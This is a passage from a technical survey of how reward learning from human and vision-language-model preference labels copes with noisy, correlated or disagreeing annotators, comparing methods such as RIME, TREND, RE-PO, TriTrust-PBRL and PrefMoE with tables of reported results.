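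Any of these effects could account for the jump. One way to distinguish them would be to measure the share of selected labels that are correct, with and without a demonstration. If the share stayed the same, the demonstration would be helping the policy and not the selection. Another way would be to turn the demonstration into clean comparisons by pairing its segments with the agent's early attempts and labelling the expert's segments as better. This would give the reward model the clean data it lacks and show how much such data help.

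RIME's warm start and TREND's demonstrations both use information from outside the noisy labels, and both made selection far more effective on at least one task. Demonstrations are more powerful because they contain information about the goal, while the warm start reflects only which states are unusual. Demonstrations are also harder to obtain, because they need somebody who can make the robot do the task. Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE's exploration phase partly to avoid the need for demonstrations.

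TREND is weaker evidence about small samples than its motivation suggests. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of noisy-label methods to limited sample sizes, but they do not state how many comparisons they used. They say that their other settings match PEBBLE's. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE up to 10,000 comparisons on Button Press and up to 50,000 on Drawer Open, while Cheng and colleagues used 20,000 on Button Press and 80,000 on Hammer at a 30% error rate. If TREND used similar numbers, it had about as many labels as an image classifier has training images, and its success shows that peer selection can work while the policy changes, but not that it can work with few comparisons.

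### Labels from a vision-language model

TREND's last experiment used labeling errors made by a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, instead of errors designed by researchers. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) introduced a way to replace the human teacher with such a model. The program shows the model images from the two sides of a comparison, along with a description of the task, and asks which is closer to the goal. For TREND, Huang and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024.

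On Drawer Open, 60.7% of its answers were correct, 36.4% were wrong, and 2.9% expressed no preference. The program skipped the pairs with no preference, so 37.5% of the labels used were wrong. With these labels, the original algorithm succeeded about 20% of the time, and about 40% with one demonstration added. TREND reached about 90%. Part of that gap may come from an extra demonstration, since the paper lists two for TREND on this task but mentions only one for the baseline.

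The number of labels was probably large here too. *RL-VLM-F* collects 40 comparisons every 4,000 steps on this task, so a run of a million steps, the length shown in TREND's charts, would collect 10,000.

The result is encouraging because a vision-language model's errors are unlikely to be uniform. It may misread the same camera angle every time, and three reward models trained on its answers could all learn the same error. On Drawer Open this evidently did not happen often enough to matter. On Hammer and Button Press the vision-language model's error rate rose to as much as 50%, and both TREND and the baseline struggled. If errors at that rate are uniform, the labels contain no information about the task, so no selection method can help.

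## When errors fall mostly on similar behaviours

In most of the experiments so far, a script flipped every label with the same probability, so the errors stayed identically distributed even as the behaviour shifted during training. People's errors are less evenly spread across pairs. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the better one, judging 60 pairs for each size of gap between the clips' true rewards. As the gap shrank, their choices matched the true reward less often, even though they knew the tasks well. Vision-language models showed the same pattern in *RL-VLM-F*, where their labels became more accurate as the two images differed more in progress toward the goal.

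The Bradley–Terry model already predicts some of this concentration of errors on similar behaviours, because it makes contrary answers rarer as the difference in reward grows. If an annotator's errors follow that pattern, naive training models them correctly, and they reduce the information in the labels without biasing the learned rewards. But errors on close pairs can depart from the pattern. An annotator may guess whenever two clips look alike, or may pick the wrong one every time because of a misleading detail, such as livelier movement.

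### Asking about the pairs that are hardest to judge

The program's method of choosing pairs determines how many close ones an annotator sees. RIME and most competing methods use disagreement sampling, which selects from a batch of random pairs those on which the three reward models' predictions vary most. The aim is to choose pairs whose labels will change the reward model.

Mu and colleagues proved that this rule favours near ties, under a simplifying assumption. Suppose each reward model estimates the total reward of every segment with a random error of the same typical size. The variance of the predicted probability is then approximately

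μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t)

where μ is the average predicted probability and t depends only on the size of the errors. The product μ(1 − μ) is largest when μ is one half, which means a tie. The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. An error of 0.5 in the margin moves the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.62 at a tie, but only from 0.993 to 0.996 at a margin of 5.

In practice the errors vary in size, because reward models are less accurate on behaviour they have not seen. A pair that contains a new kind of movement can cause strong disagreement even if one segment is far better. Disagreement sampling therefore collects both near ties and unfamiliar pairs.

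To see how many of these pairs are hard to judge, Mu and colleagues wrote a scripted teacher that labels a pair at random if the two runs that the segments come from differ in total reward by less than 30% of the agent's recent average. With disagreement sampling, the teacher could tell the segments apart in only 24% to 36% of pairs on four walking and running tasks. It labelled those pairs correctly, but half of its random labels were wrong, so its overall error rate was between 32% and 38%.

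Their own algorithm first teaches the agent a range of distinct skills, then favours pairs that combine disagreement with a large predicted difference between the skills. This raised the share of distinguishable pairs to between 29% and 48%. *CLARIFY* (2025) takes a similar approach. It uses past answers to learn which pairs annotators can tell apart, and applies disagreement sampling only after increasing the share of those pairs.

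Close pairs can still be worth asking about. Lee and colleagues compared sampling rules on a four-legged robot with 2,000 comparisons. Disagreement sampling drew more near ties than random sampling, yet the agent trained with it earned higher returns. However, their teacher recognised near ties and labelled them as ties, so its answers were correct. The experiment does not show whether disagreement sampling still helps when the teacher guesses on near ties.

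### Placing the errors on purpose

Li and colleagues tested what happens when errors depend on the pair. They replaced the constant error rate ε with the noise function N(A, B), so the probability that the noisy teacher prefers A is

P(A)(1 − N(A, B)) + (1 − P(A))N(A, B)

where P(A) is the probability that an error-free teacher prefers A. In the experiments, P(A) is always 0 or 1. The value of N does not depend on which segment comes first. Their variants differ in where N is high:

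- Similarity noise strikes segments that resemble each other. One example of the function is N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two segments' recorded states and actions. A segment of 50 steps contains between 1,150 and 4,500 numbers, depending on the robot. A second version measures distance after a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short code, has compressed each segment to between 128 and 512 numbers.
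- Magnitude noise strikes pairs in which one robot uses much larger joint torques than the other, on the theory that violent movement looks unstable and confuses annotators.
- Margin noise strikes the pairs for which the current reward model predicts the smallest margins. To reach a 20% error rate, it flips the labels on the 20% of pairs with the smallest predicted margins and no others.
- Hybrid noise ranks pairs by α times a similarity or magnitude score plus 1 − α times the reward model's uncertainty.

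The formula given for magnitude noise can't be the whole procedure. It assigns probabilities p and 1 − p to the two orders of the same pair, so if the order is random, half of all labels would be wrong at any setting. But the experiments held the error rate at chosen values, presumably by ranking the pairs.

Margin noise also produces a higher error rate than human confusion, because this teacher mislabels every pair it selects, while a person who cannot tell two clips apart is still right half the time. The teacher also selects pairs using the reward model's predictions, which no annotator sees.

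In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained RIME on three simulated robots: the running robot HalfCheetah, the four-legged Quadruped and Walker. They used 4,000 comparisons for Quadruped and 1,000 for each of the others. They tested error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs for each setting. The table shows some of the final returns, as means and standard deviations.

| Task and errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
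|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, uniform flips | 848 ± 99 | 633 ± 153 | 363 ± 177 | 120 ± 104 |
| Walker, similarity | 777 ± 139 | 658 ± 147 | 517 ± 228 | 360 ± 166 |
| Walker, VAE similarity | 884 ± 163 | 814 ± 121 | 663 ± 173 | 94 ± 90 |
| Walker, magnitude hybrid | 728 ± 98 | 560 ± 33 | 338 ± 201 | 90 ± 64 |
| HalfCheetah, uniform flips | 652 ± 84 | 555 ± 79 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 |
| HalfCheetah, similarity | 585 ± 81 | 568 ± 64 | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 |
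| HalfCheetah, margin | 550 ± 222 | 455 ± 136 | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 |
| HalfCheetah, similarity hybrid | 562 ± 89 | 508 ± 124 | 295 ± 132 | 0 ± 0 |
| Quadruped, uniform flips | 575 ± 270 | 328 ± 168 | 313 ± 194 | 102 ± 25 |
| Quadruped, magnitude | 568 ± 168 | 419 ± 123 | 216 ± 70 | 107 ± 56 |
| Quadruped, similarity hybrid | 326 ± 179 | 231 ± 94 | 156 ± 129 | 91 ± 46 |

On HalfCheetah, whether RIME learned anything could depend on where the errors fell. At a 40% error rate, it scored 309 with uniform flips but almost nothing with margin noise or the similarity hybrid. On Walker, several noise variants did less harm than uniform flips. At a 30% error rate, the score was 663 with VAE similarity noise and 363 with uniform flips, a difference of 2.7 standard errors.

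Feature-dependent noise, tested in seven variants at four noise rates, did more harm than uniform flips in 26 of 28 cases on HalfCheetah, 21 of 28 on Quadruped and 11 of 28 on Walker. An adversarial variant, which used the correct labels to place errors where RIME's filter would miss them, did more harm than uniform flips on most tasks but less on Walker.

One hybrid or another gave the lowest score in ten of the twelve combinations of task and rate, partly because Li and colleagues tuned the magnitude hybrid. They tried several values of α for each task and rate and kept one, apparently the most damaging.

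### Denoising against keeping every label

Li and colleagues also trained three algorithms that keep every label: PEBBLE, which trains naively; RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where the reward models are uncertain; and SURF, which adds labels predicted by the reward model. They report the share of cases in which RIME was not consistently the best of the four: 94% on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. They conclude that methods without denoising can outperform RIME in most settings.

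They do not explain how they counted, and their final returns give lower figures. At least one of the other three algorithms beat RIME in 81% of cases on HalfCheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped. Even these figures make RIME look worse than it is, because each of four equally good algorithms would miss first place 75% of the time. RIME also lost to at least one other algorithm in half of the cases with uniform flips, the kind of error it was designed to handle. In direct comparisons under feature-dependent noise, naive training beat RIME in 30 of 84 cases on these three tasks.

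A better test of the noise is to compare each algorithm's score when the errors fall on random pairs with its score when they fall on close pairs. Li and colleagues also ran three robot-arm tasks, with 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. The table covers similarity noise, margin noise and the hybrid of the two, at all four rates.

| Training and tasks | Cases in which errors on close pairs did more harm than uniform flips |
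|---|---|
| RIME, walking and running | 24 of 36 |
| RIME, robot arm | 33 of 36 |
| Naive, walking and running | 17 of 36 |
| Naive, robot arm | 9 of 36 |

On the arm tasks, errors on close pairs (similarity noise) usually harmed naive training less than uniform flips did, but they nearly always harmed RIME more. On Hammer at a 20% error rate, RIME scored 2,616 with uniform flips and 1,066 with similarity noise, while naive training rose from 1,608 to 2,023.

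The counts somewhat overstate the evidence, because the three variants share the same uniform baseline at each rate, and at high error rates naive training had often learned so little that small differences determine the count. Still, the contrast is large, and it appears on the tasks with the most data. RIME did worse than naive training on Hammer, which had up to 80,000 comparisons, so a shortage of comparisons cannot explain that result.

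### Why selection keeps the wrong labels

RIME trains on labels with a low loss, so it catches errors that contradict a confident prediction but can miss errors near a tie, where the model has no confident prediction. If the reward model correctly prefers A by a margin of 0.2, the correct label has a loss of 0.60 and the flipped one a loss of 0.80. On Walker, RIME's threshold ended at 0.972, which lets through any wrong label on a pair with a predicted margin below 0.5. The filter also drops correct labels on unfamiliar pairs that the model orders wrongly, such as those showing the walker's first step. Disagreement sampling selects both kinds of pair, so the filter receives many labels whose loss is a misleading sign of whether they are correct.

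Naive training is affected in the opposite way. A flipped label does the most damage on a wide pair. It outweighs 148 correct labels at a margin of 5, but only 1.2 at a margin of 0.2. Moving errors from wide pairs to close ones therefore helps naive training by removing the most damaging errors, but leaves RIME with fewer errors it can detect. This would produce the pattern in the table above, though Li and colleagues did not measure which labels RIME kept.

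Consistent errors are worse than random guesses. If the teacher is wrong on every pair of a certain kind, the reward model learns the reverse order for those pairs, as it would learn any other pattern. The wrong labels then have a low loss, and correct labels on similar pairs have a high one. TREND's peer selection is unlikely to help much, because its three reward models learn from the same consistent errors. Li and colleagues could not test TREND because its code was not public.

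Under margin noise, the errors in each feedback session fall on the pairs for which the current reward model's predictions are least certain. Training on that session's labels changes which pairs those are, so the next session's errors fall on different pairs. A method that learned where the errors fell in one session would look for them in the wrong place in the next.

When the kind of error is known, a simple filter can work better than one based on loss. In another test on Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues gave the most similar pairs less weight in RIME's training or removed them. When the error rate was known, they removed that share of the pairs, starting with the most similar, so a 30% rate left 70% of the data. This consistently beat ordinary RIME. When the rate was unknown, they kept only the least similar 500 of the 1,000 pairs, which still helped at error rates of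 30% and 40%. At those rates, losing half the data did less harm than training on the errors in it. But the test assumes that the experimenter knows what confuses the annotator.

### How much a guess costs

The uniform-flip rule underestimates the value of labels from an annotator who guesses only on close pairs. Suppose the annotator guesses on a share g of the pairs and is right on the rest. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is ε = g/2, and a share 1 − 2ε of the labels is reliable. The guesses pull the model's predictions toward one half, which is nearly correct for a close pair, so they do little damage. The n comparisons are therefore equivalent to about n(1 − 2ε) clean ones, compared with n(1 − 2ε)² for uniform flips.

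| Error rate | Reliable labels per 1,000, guessing on close pairs | Effective sample size per 1,000, uniform flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 360 |
| 30% | 400 | 160 |
| 40% | 200 | 40 |
| 45% | 100 | 10 |

A third annotator is always wrong on close pairs and right on the rest. At a 30% error rate, this annotator gives 700 correct labels in 1,000, more than the guesser's 400 reliable ones, but the other 300 consistently train the reward model to rank close pairs in the wrong order. Three annotators with the same error rate can therefore have very different effects.

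Even harmless guesses limit what the reward model can learn, and more so as training continues. Clear pairs let it learn coarse distinctions, such as that standing is better than lying down. Once the agent can run, most new pairs compare one decent run with another, and an annotator who guesses on close pairs adds little information. The error rate then rises because of the change in the policy, even if the annotator labels as before.

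### A vision-language annotator wrong almost half the time

Li and colleagues also collected labels from three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on two tasks: CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and Soccer, where a robot arm has to push a ball into a goal. The prompts followed those in *RL-VLM-F*, and the program discarded pairs for which the model's answer was uncertain or indicated no difference. For each model, they trained one agent on its labels and another on labels flipped uniformly at random at the model's error rate. Higher returns are better, and CartPole returns are negative, so the best CartPole scores are those closest to zero.

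| Task and annotator | Wrong labels | Return, annotator's labels | Return, uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest annotator got 45.8% of the CartPole labels wrong, and the agent still learned to balance the pole fairly well. With uniform flips at that rate, the agent failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the errors were on pairs of similar images. In one such pair, the pole leans at almost the same angle in both images, but to the right in one and to the left in the other. A wrong label for this pair gives no false information about whether an upright pole is better than a fallen one. If all the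 errors came from guessing on such pairs, about 8% of the labels would have been reliable, compared with an effective sample size of 0.7% of the labels under uniform flips.

The other rows give less support to the idea that an annotator's errors are mild. The annotator's labels beat uniform flips in only two of the six comparisons. On CartPole with 7% errors, uniform flips did much less harm than the annotator's mistakes. On Soccer, no annotator's labels led to a solution. Some errors there had nothing to do with similarity. In one case, the annotator reported that the ball was out of view when it was already in the goal. An error like that can recur whenever the ball reaches the goal, which is the outcome the reward is supposed to encourage.

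The experiment is also very small. The larger annotators had one run each, and single runs can vary widely. On Soccer, the agent trained with 35.6% uniform flips scored 362 and the one with 29.6% scored 3. The case for mild errors depends on one large difference on an easy task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), however, reports that agents trained with *RL-VLM-F* on labels close to chance could end up with lower returns than agents that used only the task's sparse reward.

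### Students teaching a backflip

The best evidence on human errors comes from five students who taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Cheng and colleagues told them only that the goal was a backflip. Each student trained separate agents, so no agent learned from a mixture of opinions. The students gave each agent 100 labels, in ten sessions of ten. They labelled for about five minutes out of a total of 20, and spent most of the time waiting for the agents to train.

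RIME learned the backflip even though nearly 40% of the students' labels contradicted the experts' reward function. If the students were guessing on close pairs and right on clear ones, about 20 of each agent's 100 labels were reliable, compared with about four under the uniform-flip rule. Twenty is still few, but it is closer to the 50 labels PEBBLE had used to learn a backflip.

Some of the apparent errors may have been accurate reports of a different idea of a good backflip. Cheng and colleagues do not say how the errors were distributed between close and clear pairs, so we cannot tell from their results whether this explanation or guessing is correct.

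PEBBLE did clearly worse than RIME with labels from the same students, although naive training like PEBBLE's should cope fairly well if the errors are guesses on close pairs. Either some of the errors fell on clear pairs, where RIME could detect them, or RIME's pretrained reward model gave it an advantage that had little to do with errors. The second explanation is plausible because the first session had only ten labels.

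The experiment had five students and one task, and a backflip may be easy to teach. RIME scored poorly on Walker with 10,000 comparisons and 40% uniform flips, but Walker is a different robot, so that result can't show whether the backflip was easy. The experiment lacks a control in which a scripted teacher gives 100 backflip labels and flips 40% of them at random. This control would need no human time. If RIME failed with that teacher, the students' success would have depended on where their errors fell. If it succeeded, the task would be too easy to show whether that mattered.

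## Comparisons that share a prompt or an annotator

The comparisons used to train reward models for language models are often not independent, because many share a prompt or an annotator. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 tuned on human judgements. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,000 training prompts would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

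When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so one pass trains the model on that response eight times. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses. The model then scores each response once, and each prompt contributes to only one update. This took less computation, and they report much better validation accuracy, though without figures. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this batching as usual practice.

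Batching prevents the repeated updates, but it cannot correct a mistake in the ranking itself, which affects several pairs at once.

### One misjudged response, eight wrong labels

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 labels, but the labels depend on only nine rewards. Since only differences between rewards matter, there are eight independent quantities to learn. If the annotator misreads the best response and ranks it last, but puts the others in the right order, eight of the 36 labels are wrong, an error rate of 22%. All eight are comparisons involving the best response, so together they make it look like the worst. If each label were wrong independently with 22% probability, the chance that more than half of those eight labels were wrong would be under 2%.

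An isolated flip is easier to detect because it conflicts with other labels. If only the label between the best and the worst response were wrong, each of the seven responses in between would form a cycle with them, in which the best beats it, it beats the worst, and the worst beats the best. No set of rewards can satisfy all three labels. Labels taken from a ranking never form such cycles, even when the ranking is badly wrong, so some set of rewards fits all 36. Methods that look for isolated outliers, such as small-loss selection or R3M, therefore find no inconsistency within the prompt.

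The mistake can still be detected if the reward model has learned from other prompts what a good response looks like. All eight labels then have a high loss, and adding up the losses for each response would give stronger evidence of the mistake than assessing each pair separately.

Most ranking mistakes are probably smaller. Moving a response down by k places flips k pairs, so swapping two neighbours flips only one. Neighbouring responses are the hardest to tell apart, so many ranking errors should resemble isolated flips on close pairs.

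### Splitting a ranking or modelling it whole

Another option is to train on the whole ranking. The Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are two responses, treats the annotator as choosing the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of the rewards of all responses not yet ranked.

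In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) compared training on whole rankings with splitting them into pairs, for rewards that are linear in known features. They proved that both methods converge to the true rewards. Their error bound for split rankings shrinks with the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. With enough data, training on whole rankings is more accurate. It also had the smaller error in simulations with up to 500 rankings of four or nine responses, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine.

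For responses of nearly equal quality, the variance formulas show how much the pairs from a ranking overlap. When a ranking of nine responses is split into 36 pairs, the pairs carry about as much information as 11 independent comparisons, and the whole ranking carries about as much as 12. For a ranking of four, the 6 pairs are equivalent to 3.6 independent comparisons and the whole ranking to 3.8. Splitting therefore loses little information, and the greater danger is treating the 36 pairs as independent.

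These figures assume that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. Under that model, pairs with no response in common are independent, so a ranking of nine responses contains four fully independent pairs. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) warns that even this independence may be an artefact of the model. If a ranking contained several copies of the same two responses, one person would be unlikely to judge each copy independently.

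Modelling the whole ranking does not protect against a gross misjudgement either. Suppose one response beats eight equally good others by a reward margin of 2. With split pairs, a ranking that puts it last lowers its reward about seven times as much as a correct ranking raises it. With the whole-ranking loss, it is about ten times as much. Zhu and colleagues did not test rankings with such errors.

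### Errors that follow the annotator

An annotator's habits can affect all of their labels, even when the prompts differ. Suppose we want to know whether people in general prefer longer answers, and we ask five annotators to judge 20 pairs each of equally good answers, one long and one short. An annotator who is unusually fond of long answers will pick them again and again, so the 100 labels contain less information about this than one label from each of 100 people would.

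Researchers who run trials in schools and clinics have the same problem with pupils in one class or patients of one practice. They measure the loss with the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per annotator and ρ is the correlation between one annotator's errors. The effective number of labels is the actual number divided by the design effect. In the fields that use the formula, most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2. The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.1.

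| Annotators | Labels each | Total labels | Design effect | Effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 2.9 | 34 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200.9 | 50 |

With five annotators, 100 labels give about as much information as 34 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the share who prefer long answers is then 17 percentage points, compared with 10 if the labels were independent. More labels from the same five people hardly help, because the effective number of labels cannot exceed 50, the number of annotators divided by ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that analyses that ignore such grouping produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

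A dataset has no single ρ, because ρ depends on what the reward model is learning. The same five annotators may have strong and differing tastes in length but make unrelated mistakes about facts. Their labels would then be good evidence about accuracy but poor evidence about length. Correlated flips do not bias loss correction if the average error rate is right, but they make the result less reliable for a given number of labels.

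### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually check for overfitting by holding out some of the data for validation. If they choose the held-out pairs at random, pairs from the same ranking end up in both the training and validation sets. Suppose one of the eight wrong labels from the ranking that puts the best response last lands in the validation set. Training on the other seven makes the reward model score that response low, so the model predicts the held-out wrong label and its validation accuracy goes up. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in the same set prevents this. To detect overfitting to an annotator's habits, researchers also have to keep each annotator's labels in one set.

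Ouyang and colleagues split their data by the customer who submitted each prompt. In a separate experiment, they divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of the preferences of annotators in the group left out. A random split would have hidden this gap of nearly three points. The gap is small, perhaps because the annotators were about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test and worked from shared instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed only about 73% of the time, so the reward models matched an annotator's preferences about as often as another annotator did.

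Putting comparisons that share a prompt or an annotator in both the training and validation sets also interferes with noisy-label methods. Cross-validation will tend to pick too low an error rate ε, because errors shared by both sets look like correct labels. Early stopping will come too late for the same reason.

### What an annotator's identity is worth

Dependence between labels can also be useful, because a method can learn how often each annotator is wrong if the dataset records who gave each label. For close pairs, the effective sample size is n(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate. A method that ignores identities has to use the average error rate in this formula, while one that knows each annotator's rate can apply the formula to each annotator separately and add up the results.

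| Annotators, with equal numbers of labels | Overall error rate | Worth of 1,000 labels, identities ignored | Worth of 1,000 labels, each annotator's rate known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accurate, one who reverses every answer | 25% | 250 | 1,000 |
| Three accurate, one who answers at random | 12.5% | 563 | 750 |
| Half wrong 10% of the time, half wrong 30% | 20% | 360 | 400 |

The benefit is large when one annotator is hostile or has misread the instructions, but modest when annotators differ only in how careful they are. In practice the benefit is smaller than in the table, because the method has to estimate the rates.

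### RE-PO: a learned error rate for each annotator

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) estimates these rates while training a language model. It gives each annotator k a reliability η, the probability that a label from that annotator is correct, and alternates between two steps.

1. For every label, it computes the probability w that the label is correct. If p is the probability that the current model gives to the recorded label, then w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
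2. It trains the model on the recorded label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. It also moves each annotator's reliability toward the average w of that annotator's labels.

Suppose a label contradicts the model on a pair with a margin of 2, so p is 0.119. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.55, and RE-PO gives the label slightly more weight than its opposite. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.17, and RE-PO trains mostly on the opposite label.

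The resulting gradient equals that of forward correction with ε = 1 − η. In the example, the label from the more reliable annotator gives a gradient of magnitude 0.43 with respect to the margin, as forward correction does at a 10% error rate. RE-PO is therefore forward correction with a separate, learned error rate for each annotator.

Its main experiments did not use this feature because the datasets did not identify annotators. Cao and colleagues instead treated all labels as coming from one person and learned a single reliability. The table shows some of their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. In this benchmark, a language model judges answers against reference answers.

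| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO (backward correction) | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Forward correction beat backward correction here, as it usually did in Patrini and colleagues' image experiments. The 7-point gain on Mistral depends on tuning. Cao and colleagues started the reliability at 0.9 and updated it at a rate of 0.1. The other settings they tried scored between 30.1% and 33.4%, and they compared settings on the same benchmark they used to measure the gain. With another training objective, CPO, label smoothing scored higher than RE-PO on Mistral.

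Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with a separate reliability for each annotator on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% on Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama. Most annotators ended with a reliability near 1, and a smaller group ended well below it, whatever the starting value. Cao and colleagues did not run RE-PO on MultiPref with a single shared reliability, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from knowing who gave each label.

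RE-PO also needs a model that is already mostly right. Cao and colleagues proved that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities match the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause RE-PO to treat wrong labels as correct. Their experiments began with models that already followed instructions well, whereas a robot's reward model usually starts without any training on the task.

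### Trust, ignore or flip

Hosseini and colleagues did start from an untrained reward model. Their algorithm, TriTrust-PBRL, builds on PEBBLE and gives each annotator a trust value α that multiplies the margin:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αm))

A positive α means that the annotator tends to agree with the reward model. When α is near zero, the annotator's labels have almost no influence, and when it is negative, the algorithm reverses them. Unlike RE-PO's reliability, α implies that an annotator errs most often on pairs with similar rewards. The annotators do not need to label the same pairs, because all their labels train the same reward model.

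Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities in the formula unchanged, so the labels fit a correct reward function and its exact opposite equally well. An agent trained on the opposite would learn to do the task as badly as possible. Hosseini and colleagues use the majority to choose between the two. They start with equal trust in every annotator and zero reward for all behaviour, so the larger group determines the direction of the first updates. Trust then rises for annotators who agree with that direction.

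A test of this rule without an agent used 256 simulated labels per annotator and 200 runs. The algorithm found the correct direction in every run with three reliable annotators and one who tended to give reversed answers, but in none with one reliable annotator and three who tended to reverse. With a reliable majority, starting from large random rewards instead of zero cut the success rate from 100% to 36%.

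The algorithm also worked with few comparisons. On a simulated walker with five annotators, Hosseini and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 5,000. With two reliable annotators and three who answered at random, the return after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one of the random annotators with one who consistently gave the wrong label raised it to 533, because such labels are informative once the algorithm inverts them. The gain averaged 98 points over four such replacements and disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

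They also tried an error model like RE-PO's, in which each annotator has a fixed probability of reporting the correct label. It levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for the full algorithm, and became unstable late in training. But the simulated annotators suited signed trust perfectly, because each had one fixed tendency to agree, guess or disagree. A real annotator may be good at judging walking but bad at judging falling, which a single trust value cannot represent.

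### Several reward functions instead of one

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without using annotators' identities. The model contains four sub-models that share a common base. A small network takes the whole segment as input and sets each sub-model's weight, and the final reward is the weighted average of their outputs. The idea is that one sub-model might learn to reward a steady gait while another rewards speed. A penalty on uneven use keeps any one sub-model from dominating.

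The PrefMoE experiments used fixed sets of human comparisons, with 2,000 pairs labelled by 100 people for the walking and running tasks. That is about 20 labels per person, too few to estimate each person's reliability precisely. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on these tasks, and a version with only one sub-model averaged 77.4. With a further 30% of the labels flipped, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and the single-model version kept 74%.

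PrefMoE's weights depend only on the behaviour, so when two people disagree about the same pair, it gives both the same reward and still averages their opinions. Some of its advantage may come from its larger size. The best evidence for the paper's explanation is a test that varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of pairs fixed. One sub-model did about as well as four with ten annotators, but clearly worse with 100.

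Yuan and colleagues also adapted RIME to these fixed datasets, a rare test of small-loss selection on a small set of human labels without a changing policy. On the walking and running tasks, RIME averaged 67.3, compared with 60.7 for a plain reward model that also scores each step separately. On five robot-arm tasks with ten annotators, both methods had a success rate of about 63%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the arm labels contained few random errors, so RIME's filter mostly removed informative labels on ambiguous pairs. Part of RIME's gain on the walking and running tasks may come from averaging three networks.

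The paper uses a 90/10 split to choose when to stop training and does not mention putting different annotators in each part. The chosen models may therefore have fitted the habits of particular annotators.

### When disagreement is taste

All these methods except PrefMoE assume one correct answer for every pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that record each annotator's answer and found that people often disagreed for good reasons. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five people did.

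Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, by hand, allowing several causes for each. Response length was a cause of 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, annotators disagreed over whether a 53-word or a 356-word answer to a question about gold and silver necklaces was better. Errors in the responses were a cause of only 14% and 24%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, though the sorting took judgement and the sorters agreed only moderately.

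Cao and colleagues also used MultiPref to test separate reliabilities for each annotator. RE-PO lowers an annotator's reliability when the labels keep contradicting the model, whether the annotator is careless or simply likes longer answers than most people do. *NUTMEG* (2025) criticizes annotator-competence models in general for treating consensus as correct, which can discard the valid views of a minority. Its own method uses each annotator's group membership to remove noise while keeping disagreements between groups. A higher win rate on AlpacaEval does not show whether RE-PO removed errors or minority tastes, because the benchmark measures agreement with a single automatic judge.

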